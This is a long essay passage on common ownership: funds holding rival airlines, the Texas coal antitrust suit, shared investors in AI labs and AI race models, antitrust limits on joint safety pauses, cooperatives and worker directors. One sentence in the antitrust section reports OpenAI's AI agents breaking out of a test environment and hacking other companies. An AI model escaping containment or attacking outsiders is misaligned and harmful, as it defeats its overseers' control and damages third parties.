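Even people who accept the statistics may wonder how a fund would get an airline to charge more. Hemphill and Kahan (2020), in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, imagine a fund called WhiteRock that owns 10 percent each of American and Delta. If WhiteRock persuaded both airlines to cut capacity, both would earn more, and shareholders who owned only American would be pleased. In the profit-weight model, WhiteRock gets American to give up profit for Delta's benefit. This is harder because American's other shareholders would lose money and have good reason to object.

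Most of the statistical studies test only for this second kind of behaviour, so they do not show that funds organise cartels. Hemphill and Kahan doubt that funds could do so route by route, since their staff would need to know the business in detail and check that the airline complied. They also doubt that funds would try, since fund managers earn small fees that give them little reason to supervise companies or to risk a lawsuit and a scandal. Index funds have the weakest incentives of any large shareholder to intervene, although their similar stakes in all the competitors make them look like the obvious suspects.

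Hemphill and Kahan find one mechanism plausible, which they call selective omission. For example, a fund that owns shares in both American and Delta presses American to reduce waste, which benefits American and the fund's whole portfolio. But the fund says nothing when American considers a price cut that would help American and hurt Delta. This would leave no emails mentioning higher fares, and a judge could not easily order a shareholder to speak up.

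Some evidence suggests that common owners also use more active methods. Shekita (2022) collected thirty cases in which they intervened, such as investors using airlines' public earnings calls to push for capacity cuts. In 2015 the Big Three voted against Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who reportedly wanted faster sales growth at the chemical company DuPont. The thirty cases show that such interventions happen, but not that they are common, and the funds might have opposed Peltz for many reasons unrelated to limiting competition.

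Goshen and Levit (2025), in *Common Ownership and Hedge Fund Activism*, describe how large funds that own shares in many companies could push down wages without intending to. The funds favour rules that make managers easy to remove, because they believe this is good for shareholders. Activist hedge funds then use these rules to make companies pay out cash and invest less. If this happens across the economy, companies hire fewer people and wages fall, which raises profits throughout the large funds' portfolios.

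This theory, in which common owners help activists discipline managers, is hard to reconcile with the study of executive pay, in which they do harm by letting managers relax. The Big Three's record gives some support to both, since they opposed Peltz at DuPont but backed some of Engine No. 1's candidates at ExxonMobil. Both theories could be right in different industries, but if either strict or lax supervision counts as evidence, the hypothesis that common ownership reduces competition becomes hard to disprove.

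### Limiting what funds can own

In 2017 Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a limit on holdings in industries with only a few large companies. An investor with shares in more than one company in such an industry could own no more than 1 percent of the industry. An investor who chose a single company could own as much of it as they liked. Index funds could keep larger stakes in all the companies if they became completely passive, by not talking to managers and by casting their votes in the same proportions as everyone else.

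Suppose four fund managers each own 7 percent of each of four airlines, and everyone else's stakes are tiny. Each airline would then value each rival's profits about as much as its own, which is a profit weight of about 1. If the managers swapped shares so that each held 28 percent of a different airline, the weights would fall to about zero. Savers could stay diversified by dividing their money among the four managers' funds.

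The drawback is that each airline would then have a very large shareholder. By the formula for one block among many small holders, 28 percent of the votes gives 39 percent of the power to decide a majority vote. That would stop managers from being idle, but it would also give a fund manager real control over an airline. The limit would replace one concentration of power with another, though competition would at least restrain the new one.

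Hemphill and Kahan think such broad proposals would mostly break up fund holdings and make shareholders more passive in every industry, not just concentrated ones. If passive behaviour causes the harm, the exemption for passive funds would not prevent it. Their criticism is strong against the exemption but weaker against the limit itself, because a fund that owned only one airline would have no reason to hold it back from competing, whether or not the fund spoke to its managers.

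Some lawyers argue that no new rule is necessary. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law from 1914, forbids buying shares if doing so may substantially lessen competition, but exempts shares held solely for investment. Einer Elhauge argued in 2016 that large funds' stakes in rival companies already break this law if those stakes raise prices. Posner warned in 2021 that judges might hesitate to blame index funds, which build up their stakes gradually and don't choose the companies they buy.

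Another part of the Act bans competitors from sharing directors, but Yaron Nili found that 16 percent of S&P 1500 companies shared a director with another company in their industry in 2016. The European Commission considered common ownership when it reviewed the merger of Dow and DuPont in 2017, but competition authorities have rarely done so since.

### The coal case

In November 2024, Texas and ten other Republican states angry about climate policy filed the first big American lawsuit over common ownership, accusing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of using their shares in coal companies to reduce output. According to the complaint, three listed companies produced about 63 percent of the coal from the southern Powder River Basin in Wyoming, and the three asset managers together owned more than 30 percent of each. The states say listed coal companies cut production while privately owned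 ones did not, and that prices and profits rose.

ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that BlackRock called this "an absurd theory". BlackRock has also told the court that coal output fell because power stations were buying less, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. Falling demand should have hit private mines as well, so the comparison between listed and private companies is the states' best evidence, if the mines were otherwise similar.

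The FTC and the Justice Department supported the states in May 2025. They accepted that the law protects most index investing, but said it does not protect using shares in several competitors to reduce output across a market. In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, he relied on the managers' membership of climate groups, their public promises and their votes against coal company directors. At that stage he had to assume that the states' factual claims were true, so he did not decide whether the managers had raised coal prices.

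The case is a poor test of the common ownership hypothesis because it concerns an alleged public campaign for a political goal, not unspoken incentives to earn more. A victory for the states would not make it illegal for an investor to own a tenth of every airline without saying anything about fares.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it must not press companies to cut emissions or threaten to sell their shares to influence them, and it must try to give more savers a choice over how votes are cast. These promises would prevent another climate campaign but do nothing about selective omission or undemanding pay packages, neither of which requires Vanguard to say anything to companies. They also make Vanguard even less of a check on managers.

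Federal regulators have pushed in the same direction. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided in October 2026 not to charge the Big Three over the 2021 vote at ExxonMobil, but the agency warned that investors who join groups that campaign for new directors could lose the right to use the short disclosure form for passive shareholders. American policy has moved towards the one of Azar's three ways out that protects managers from their shareholders, although neither the states nor the SEC cited competition between airlines or banks as the reason.

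BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the coal case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss much of it, arguing that the states' claims on behalf of electricity buyers are too remote from the coal market. As of September 2026 the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on the request. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election for Texas attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*, so the suit will soon have a new leader.

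## Would shared ownership of rival AI companies slow their race?

Economists usually worry that shared owners may weaken competition, but some people would welcome that in AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking the American government to back an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They blame "intense competitive pressure" and say no lab can risk slowing down alone. An investor with shares in every lab would have less reason to want one to beat the others, so might want all of them to take more care.

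### Who owns part of more than one lab

Venture capital firms used to back only one company in each new field because they saw a stake in its direct rival as a conflict of interest, but AI has ended that custom. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* reports that at least 95 investors had stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, out of roughly 230 in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic. Sound Ventures, one of the first to back both, asked the two chief executives for permission. NDTV reports that many of the shared investors also put money into xAI. A few firms still chose between the two, including Khosla Ventures, which backed only OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures, which backed only Anthropic.

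The number of shared investors is a poor measure of their influence. The two labs raised more than $310 billion from so many sources that most investors own very little of either. When Facebook went public, by contrast, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4 percent of it and had a partner on the board.

The labs' suppliers own much more. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, but a cap currently prevents this. Google's contract limits it to 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought shares alongside the public offering. Some were tiny purchases relative to Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation.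 AMD paid $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

None of these suppliers' shares carry a general vote. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares usually gain one if the supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own part of OpenAI. Microsoft had about 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, though later fundraising has probably diluted this. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes such stakes as hedges that pay off if a technology company's own AI work falls behind.

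The suppliers' contracts probably give them more influence than their shares do. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour its competitors when computing power is short. Zinner adds that suppliers have a say over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing, but that this does not show any of them has used that influence to apply pressure.

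Competition authorities have looked at several of these partnerships. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, and warned that these companies might see sensitive technical and business information. Britain's competition authority decided in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. These inquiries mainly examined each cloud company's power over the lab it had invested in, and did not settle whether two labs compete less because they share investors.

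### Why racing labs cut corners

The argument that shared owners would make AI safer rests on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

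A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. If a lab's owners value a rival's win *k* times as much as their own lab's, then *e* = 1 − *k*, so *k* plays the same role as the profit weight in the last section.

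In the simplest version, nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If one of *n* equally careful teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

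*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If this is more than 1, they take every precaution.

Suppose *µ* is 1, so that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in ability. Two teams with full enmity then have a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they mind each other's victory half as much, the chance falls to zero. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent at full enmity and 60 percent at half.

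Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know exactly how able the other is, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with full enmity and 42 percent with half that enmity. Two fully hostile teams with no such information face a 50 percent chance. This weakens the case for shared owners, who might pass on what they learn. If they halved the enmity but also gave both teams full information, the risk would fall only from 50 to 42 percent.

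### How much risk would shared owners accept?

A smaller example shows how the owners' interests enter one decision. Two labs each have a 50 percent chance of winning. One of them can take a shortcut that raises its chance to 60 percent but adds a probability *r* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Its owners value their own lab's win at 1 and the rival's at *k*. Without the shortcut they expect 0.5 + 0.5*k*, and with it they expect (1 − *r*)(0.6 + 0.4*k*). The most risk they would accept is therefore

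*r* = 0.1(1 − *k*) / (0.6 + 0.4*k*)

| Value of a rival's win (*k*) | Most added risk the owners accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0% |

Owners who care only about their own lab would accept a one in six chance of catastrophe to take a shortcut that raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. They would accept no added risk if they profited equally from either lab, because the shortcut would only change which of their labs wins. A small stake in the rival makes little difference to how much risk they would accept.

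The example assumes that the shortcut is dangerous whichever lab wins, for instance because it makes the lab's model easier to steal. In the 2013 paper, only the winner's carelessness matters. Under that assumption, the owners would accept up to 8.3 percent at *k* = 0.5, and the results at *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 would not change.

It also leaves out the rival's response and the risk to everyone else. If both labs take the same shortcut, their advantages cancel, and they are back to even odds with more risk. Owners who turn down a shortcut at 7 percent but accept it at 6 are still risking the lives of people who own nothing in either lab.

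A third lab outside the arrangement weakens the result a lot. Suppose three labs start with equal chances of winning, and the shortcut takes 5 percentage points from each of the other two. Owners with equal stakes in two of the labs and none in the third would accept a 7 percent risk to beat it, compared with 23 percent if they owned only one lab. Shared ownership still reduces the risk they would accept, but no longer to zero. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear this kind of outside competition, because Chinese developers could catch up while American ones slowed down.

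An owner's other investments may matter more than a stake in the rival. If the owners also had other wealth worth as much as the prize, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it, they would accept a risk of at most 6.25 percent even if they owned nothing in the rival lab. A pension fund invested in the whole economy is roughly in this position, unlike a founder with nearly everything in one company.

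### The people who decide are mostly outside the overlap

All of this assumes that a lab does what its shared owners want. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders casts 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. None of those in control has disclosed a large stake in a rival lab. The weight a lab gives to its rivals' profits depends on what those in control own, so it should be close to zero at all four labs, however many investors the labs share.

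Google is an exception because the company itself owns the stake in Anthropic. It gets 13.4 percent of what Anthropic's shareholders earn, so its founders have some reason to care about Anthropic's success even though they control Google completely. At *k* = 0.134, the most added risk Google would accept in the example falls from 16.7 to 13.2 percent. The stake doesn't make Anthropic compete less aggressively with Google, because it carries no votes.

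López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, show how much shareholders' votes affect the weight a company puts on a rival's profit. Suppose each of two companies has a main owner who holds 90 percent of it and 10 percent of the other. Each company puts a weight of 0.11 on the other's profit if the small stakes bring no influence, and 0.22 if they bring influence in proportion to their size.

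The labs' behaviour so far is consistent with their giving little weight to each other's profits. In June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic already shared about 90 investors, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without their rivalry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve its AI. This is only weak evidence that shared ownership doesn't slow the race, because nobody knows how hard the two would race if they had no investors in common.

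Many of the shared owners may want the race to continue anyway. Nvidia sells chips to competing labs and earns more when they all expand at once. Anthropic alone has roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If the labs slowed down together, their suppliers would be among the first to lose money. Shareholders in general have a similar interest, because about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, by Axios's estimate. The example above doesn't account for the fact that an owner can strongly want some lab to win soon without caring which one.

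### Would shared owners want less research, or different research?

Slowing a race means doing less of some kinds of research, so studies of innovation are relevant. In the model by López and Vives, companies do research to cut their costs, and some of their discoveries leak to competitors. When companies give more weight to rivals' profits, research and output both fall if little leaks and both rise if a great deal does. At levels of leakage in between, companies do more research but produce less, so customers may be worse off despite the inventions.

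The mixed findings on innovation in the last section come from *Innovation*, by Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024). They used patents to measure how close any two listed American companies were in technology, and sales to measure how close they were in products. IBM and Intel scored 0.76 for technology but only 0.01 for products, so one could learn from the other without taking its customers. IBM and Apple were close on both, at 0.64 and 0.65. More common ownership went with more innovation at about half of the companies and less at the other half.

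These are correlations, and owners may choose companies for reasons connected with the companies' research. Antón and colleagues examined the same 2009 BlackRock deal as the airline study. They found limited evidence that shared ownership caused companies with similar technology to produce more valuable patents, and no robust evidence that it caused competitors to innovate less, the effect that would slow a race.

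Like IBM and Apple, leading AI labs use similar methods and sell similar products, so the theory doesn't predict whether shared owners would want more AI research in total. It does suggest they would want more safety research, because a way to detect deception in one lab's models may work on every lab's and probably wins few customers. They should want less of the work that mainly takes business from another lab they own. Neither study covers safety research, so this is still a guess.

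### The price of a slower race

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues for joining competitors together. It proposes that the best structure for slowing AI has one company at each stage of production, such as making chips or training models, with no company running more than one stage. No lab would be racing another, and any company along the chain could make dangerous progress harder by refusing to cooperate. If one company ran every stage, slowing AI would depend on that company's caution alone.

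Ownership is currently moving in nearly the opposite direction. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and owns part of Anthropic. Suppliers' stakes in the labs link stages of production that AI Impacts would keep separate, and the labs are still racing.

More shared ownership could also keep new labs out of the market. In a model by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), shared ownership usually softens competition and reduces the number of companies that enter a market. Fewer teams mean less danger in most versions of the racing model, but they also leave customers, staff and governments with fewer alternatives.

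Judging by the table of accepted risks, the trade would be a bad one. A weight of 0.1 hardly changes the risk owners will accept, and getting that risk down to 1 percent takes a weight of 0.9. For a weight that high, the same people would have to profit almost equally from all the leading labs and have enough control to make the labs act on that shared interest. They could use the same control to raise prices, hold down wages or decide together which governments to serve. In the 2026 dispute over military use, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and other companies accepted them. Under a common controller, all the companies would have refused or all would have accepted.

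Shared ownership looks like a poor way to slow the race. It has too little effect at today's levels, and if it were high enough to work, the public would depend on a few owners continuing to prefer caution. An agreement limited to safety would need much less shared power, if the law allowed it.

### What rival labs may agree on

A lab can pause training on its own without breaking competition law, as OpenAI did after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, applies only when companies agree to restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

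Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks most safety work between labs would pass that test. Labs can evaluate one another's models, report accidents and develop common standards. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, though only models they had already released. Such work still needs limits, because a conversation about safety tests could easily turn into one about release dates. Felstead (2025), in the longer *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns about exchanges of commercially sensitive information.

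A joint pause is much riskier, because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to produce less. Pausing for safety reasons may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was harmful. Labs would have to argue that a pause helps competition, for example by making customers willing to trust the product.

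On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want three times their losses and a court order stopping the alleged agreement. They may struggle to prove that talks about pacing amounted to an agreement to slow down.

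Shared investors who pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by holding back models could face a legal claim like the one in the coal case. The labs take much less legal risk when they ask the government to slow them all down, because American law protects lobbying even when competitors do it together.

Congress could also change the rules. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The Act can also limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review. He also suggests that the FTC and the Justice Department replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Labs can already ask the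 Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they act on it.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would exempt AI labs when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The exemption would let one lab warn another about a dangerous capability, but would not let the two agree to stop developing it.

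## Do cooperatives and worker votes keep power dispersed?

Unlike an ordinary company, a cooperative usually gives each member one vote, however much money the member has put in. Its members also deal with the firm in some way besides investing in it. Workers own worker cooperatives, such as those in the Mondragon group in Spain's Basque Country. Customers own consumer cooperatives, such as credit unions. Independent businesses own producer cooperatives, which process or sell what the businesses make. Cranberry growers, for example, own the juice company Ocean Spray.

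If Larkfield, the fictional robot maker, belonged to 200 workers on these terms, nobody could buy a majority of the votes. Anyone who wanted control would have to win over 101 workers and keep their support at the next election.

### Why investors own most large firms

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann explained why cooperatives are common in some industries and rare in others. People who deal with a firm must either own it or protect themselves by contract. Contracts work badly when the firm has a monopoly, hides the quality of what it sells or employs workers who can't easily leave. But owners have to supervise managers, bear risk and agree on decisions. Hansmann particularly emphasizes the difficulty of agreeing. Investors nearly all want higher profits, while a firm's engineers, cleaners and salespeople may want very different things.

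In this theory, ownership tends to go to the group that makes the total cost lowest, counting that group's cost of owning the firm and every other group's cost of dealing with it by contract. Suppose contracting with Larkfield costs investors $2 million a year, workers $3 million and customers $1 million, while owning it would cost investors $1 million, workers $4 million and customers $3 million. The total would be $5 million if investors owned Larkfield, $7 million if workers did and $8 million if customers did, so investors would tend to own it. If Larkfield had a monopoly, the customers' contracting cost would rise to $8 million. The total would then be $12 million under investors and $14 million under workers but still $8 million under customers, so customers would tend to own it.

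| Owners | Total cost with rival robot makers ($ million) | Total cost with a monopoly ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 |
| Workers | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 |
| Customers | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 |

Rural electricity in America was a natural monopoly, because each area could support only one power line. By the mid-1930s private utilities had connected only about one farm in ten, so farmers formed their own cooperatives with federal loans. The households on each line wanted much the same thing from it.

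The theory is less useful for understanding power, because it ignores costs to people who neither own the firm nor deal with it. It also assumes that the group with the lowest costs can afford to buy the firm, which workers often can't. Founders choose a firm's legal form, and few of them want to share control. The scarcity of worker cooperatives is therefore weak evidence that they work badly.

The plywood mills of the Pacific Northwest are some of the best evidence that cooperatives can work well. Ben Craig and John Pencavel found in 1995 that worker-owned mills produced 6 to 14 percent more than conventional mills from the same inputs. When plywood prices fell, the cooperatives mostly cut their members' pay, while conventional mills cut jobs.

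### How cooperatives lose their members' control

When a cooperative succeeds, its members have a reason to stop admitting new ones. Suppose 100 members share $10 million a year, or $100,000 each, and one more worker would add $70,000. If the newcomer joins as a member, 101 people share $10.07 million, and each of the original members loses about $300 a year. If the cooperative hires the same person for $50,000, each member gains $200. The members also gain when they replace a retiring colleague with an employee, so over time a few owners may employ everyone else.

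About 125 workers founded Olympia Veneer, the first of the plywood cooperatives, in 1921. The members increasingly hired non-members, and the few members who remained sold the company to a conventional plywood firm in 1954. The economist Gregory Dow reported in *Governing the Firm* (2003) that hired workers made up as much as 70 percent of the workforce at some European cooperatives.

Mondragon, which began in 1956 and now has about 70,000 workers, long limited non-members to 10 percent of the workforce in its cooperatives. As it grew, it bought and built factories abroad, where most workers did not become members. Its appliance maker Fagor, which had about 5,600 workers worldwide, went bankrupt in 2013. Mondragon found other jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's Basque members, but Fagor's foreign employees had no such protection.

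Power within Mondragon has stayed fairly dispersed, however. Its member cooperatives can vote to leave, unlike the divisions of an ordinary conglomerate. In December 2022, members of the lift maker Orona and the engineering group Ulma voted by more than 70 percent to do so, taking about 15 percent of Mondragon's sales with them.

Members can also sell the whole cooperative. British building societies are mortgage lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, and many had built up large reserves over several generations. One member, one vote kept any single buyer from taking control of a society, but it did not stop a majority from selling. If a society with a million members has £1 billion in reserves, converting it into a company can give each member shares worth £1,000, while future members have no vote. More than seven million people received shares when the Halifax converted in 1997. Ten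 societies converted or sold themselves to banks between 1989 and 2000, and by early 2009 none of the ten was still independent. The government had nationalised Northern Rock and part of Bradford & Bingley.

From November 1997, Nationwide, the largest building society that stayed mutual, required new members to assign any windfall from conversion to charity. They could still vote to convert, but they had much less reason to. A proposal to convert failed narrowly in 1998.

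Managers can take control without a sale if few members vote. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance in 2016, 72 percent of America's rural electric cooperatives had turnout below 10 percent in their board elections. Suppose a cooperative has a loyal bloc of 2 percent of its members, such as employees and their relatives, who always vote together, and only 5 percent of the other members vote. By the earlier formula for one block among many small holders, the bloc has 41 percent of the power:

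0.02 / (0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.41

At Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas, directors effectively chose their own successors for years. Members eventually sued and won contested elections, and in 2010 a jury convicted the former general manager of crimes that included secretly sending the cooperative's money to his brother. Boards can also be very unrepresentative of their members. The Labor Neighbor Research and Training Center examined 313 electric cooperatives in 12 southern states in 2016 and found that Black people held 4.4 percent of board seats but made up 22 percent of the local population.

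A cooperative that keeps power dispersed among its members may still use that power against outsiders. The Associated Press, a news cooperative of American newspapers, had rules that let members make it hard for local rivals to join. The Supreme Court found in 1945 that they broke competition law. Visa, which began as a cooperative of banks, lost a similar case over a rule that stopped members from issuing American Express or Discover cards. It later became an investor-owned company.

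### What worker directors change

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect part of their company's board without making them owners. According to worker-participation.eu's *board level employee representation*, this right starts at companies with 25 employees in Sweden and 1,000 in France, and Italy passed a law in May 2025 that lets unions negotiate for board seats.

German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives who run the firm. Workers elect a third of the board at companies with more than 500 employees and half at those with more than 2,000. At the larger companies, the chair can break a tie and nearly always represents the shareholders. Workers and shareholders have had full parity on the boards of coal and steel companies since 1951.

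Simple comparisons between companies with and without worker directors are misleading because the companies differ in other ways. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, avoided this problem by using a change in German law. Until August 10, 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of their board seats. The reform abolished the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. They compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. As a check, they used limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

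They estimated that worker directors raised wages by 0.4 to 2.3 percent, too little to distinguish from zero, and their main comparison ruled out an effect above 4 percent. Workers also did not get a larger share of what their firm produced.

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with such power over a firm would begin "eating it up" and that investors would stop supplying capital. Jäger and colleagues found the opposite, if anything. Companies with worker directors had more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, though the estimates are imprecise. Most of the companies were small, so the study is better evidence about workers holding a third of the board seats at a medium-sized firm than about workers holding half the seats at a very large one.

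Workers in Norway earn more at companies with worker directors, but those companies are also larger and more unionised. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) followed people who left companies without worker directors. Those who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4 percent more than former colleagues who moved to another company without them. Their pay was also safer. When the value of a firm's output fell by 10 percent, wages fell by 0.2 percent at companies with worker directors and 0.9 percent at the others. Once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for company size and unionisation, the board seats made little or no difference.

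Finland's weaker system produced some of the most encouraging results. A 1991 law gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and let each firm negotiate the form. Most chose an advisory council. If talks failed, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management group, but could not vote on hiring, dismissing or paying executives. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, estimate that the law raised output per worker by about 7 percent and cut by 14 percent the number of workers who lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce. It did not make workers less likely to quit. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so the effect on layoffs may not apply in better years.

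*A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found that in France, where industrial relations are more hostile, a 2015 requirement for large firms to have worker directors improved job quality without harming performance.

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, give three reasons why worker directors have such small effects. Shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. Many European firms already consult their staff informally. Unions, industry-wide pay agreements and labour law also deal with many of the problems that worker directors might otherwise address. American proposals for minority seats would also achieve little if weak votes are the main reason, but the seats could matter more there if the main reason is unions and labour law, which are weaker in America.

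The studies measure wages and investment more directly than control, but the voting rules suggest that worker directors have the least influence where control is most concentrated. On a board of twelve, four worker directors can win a vote if three of the eight shareholder directors join them. That can happen when shareholders disagree, or when another kind of owner has seats, as at Volkswagen. It is very unlikely at a company like Meta, where one person would have enough votes to elect all eight shareholder directors.

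Worker directors may still be useful as a source of information. In Germany, they see the same papers as other directors and also hear from people inside the firm who don't report through the chief executive. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reports that a majority of such representatives say they lack real decision-making power. Full parity might give them more power, but credible evidence on it is scarce. One study found that the 1951 parity law raised wages in coal and steel by 6 percent.

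### OpenAI's staff against its board

The strongest display of worker power at an AI company was a threat by OpenAI's employees to leave, made without any worker vote. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

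Many employees had a lot of money at stake. Their pay included units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's profits but carried no votes. Investors were about to buy some of these units at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. The sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

Employees may also have had motives other than money. The board had told staff very little about its reasons, and many employees admired Altman or feared for their work. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had heard the company would collapse without him, and that some were afraid to oppose him. The letter was public and nearly everyone signed it, so it is a poor guide to how each employee would have voted in a secret ballot.

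The staff checked the power of four directors who had barely explained themselves, but the larger effect of their revolt was to remove the board's check on Altman. The revolt also depended on Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, whose job offers made the threat to leave believable, so it is hard to say how much of the power belonged to the workers.

Giving the staff votes would not have changed the outcome. If OpenAI had been a worker cooperative, its members could have reinstated Altman legally and with less trouble. Worker control can protect employees from a bad manager, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a manager the employees like. Changing how employees were paid might have helped more. Mondragon's members, for example, can't sell their stakes to outside investors, so they have no large payout to lose when they vote against a successful manager.

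### Proposals for cooperative AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes that AI companies set up worker committees, give workers board seats and create councils of experts and randomly chosen or rotating members of the public, which might also hold a board seat. It cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. Ginkgo's founders counted as employees too, so such shares can also entrench them.

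*Shared Code* praises German codetermination for encouraging long-term investment, and the evidence loosely supports this. But the paper is too optimistic about how much say workers get from a minority of board seats. It does warn that employees may not act in the public interest when a small, highly paid group has a lot to gain. A public council could correct for that, as long as the company's leaders don't choose its members or control what information it receives.

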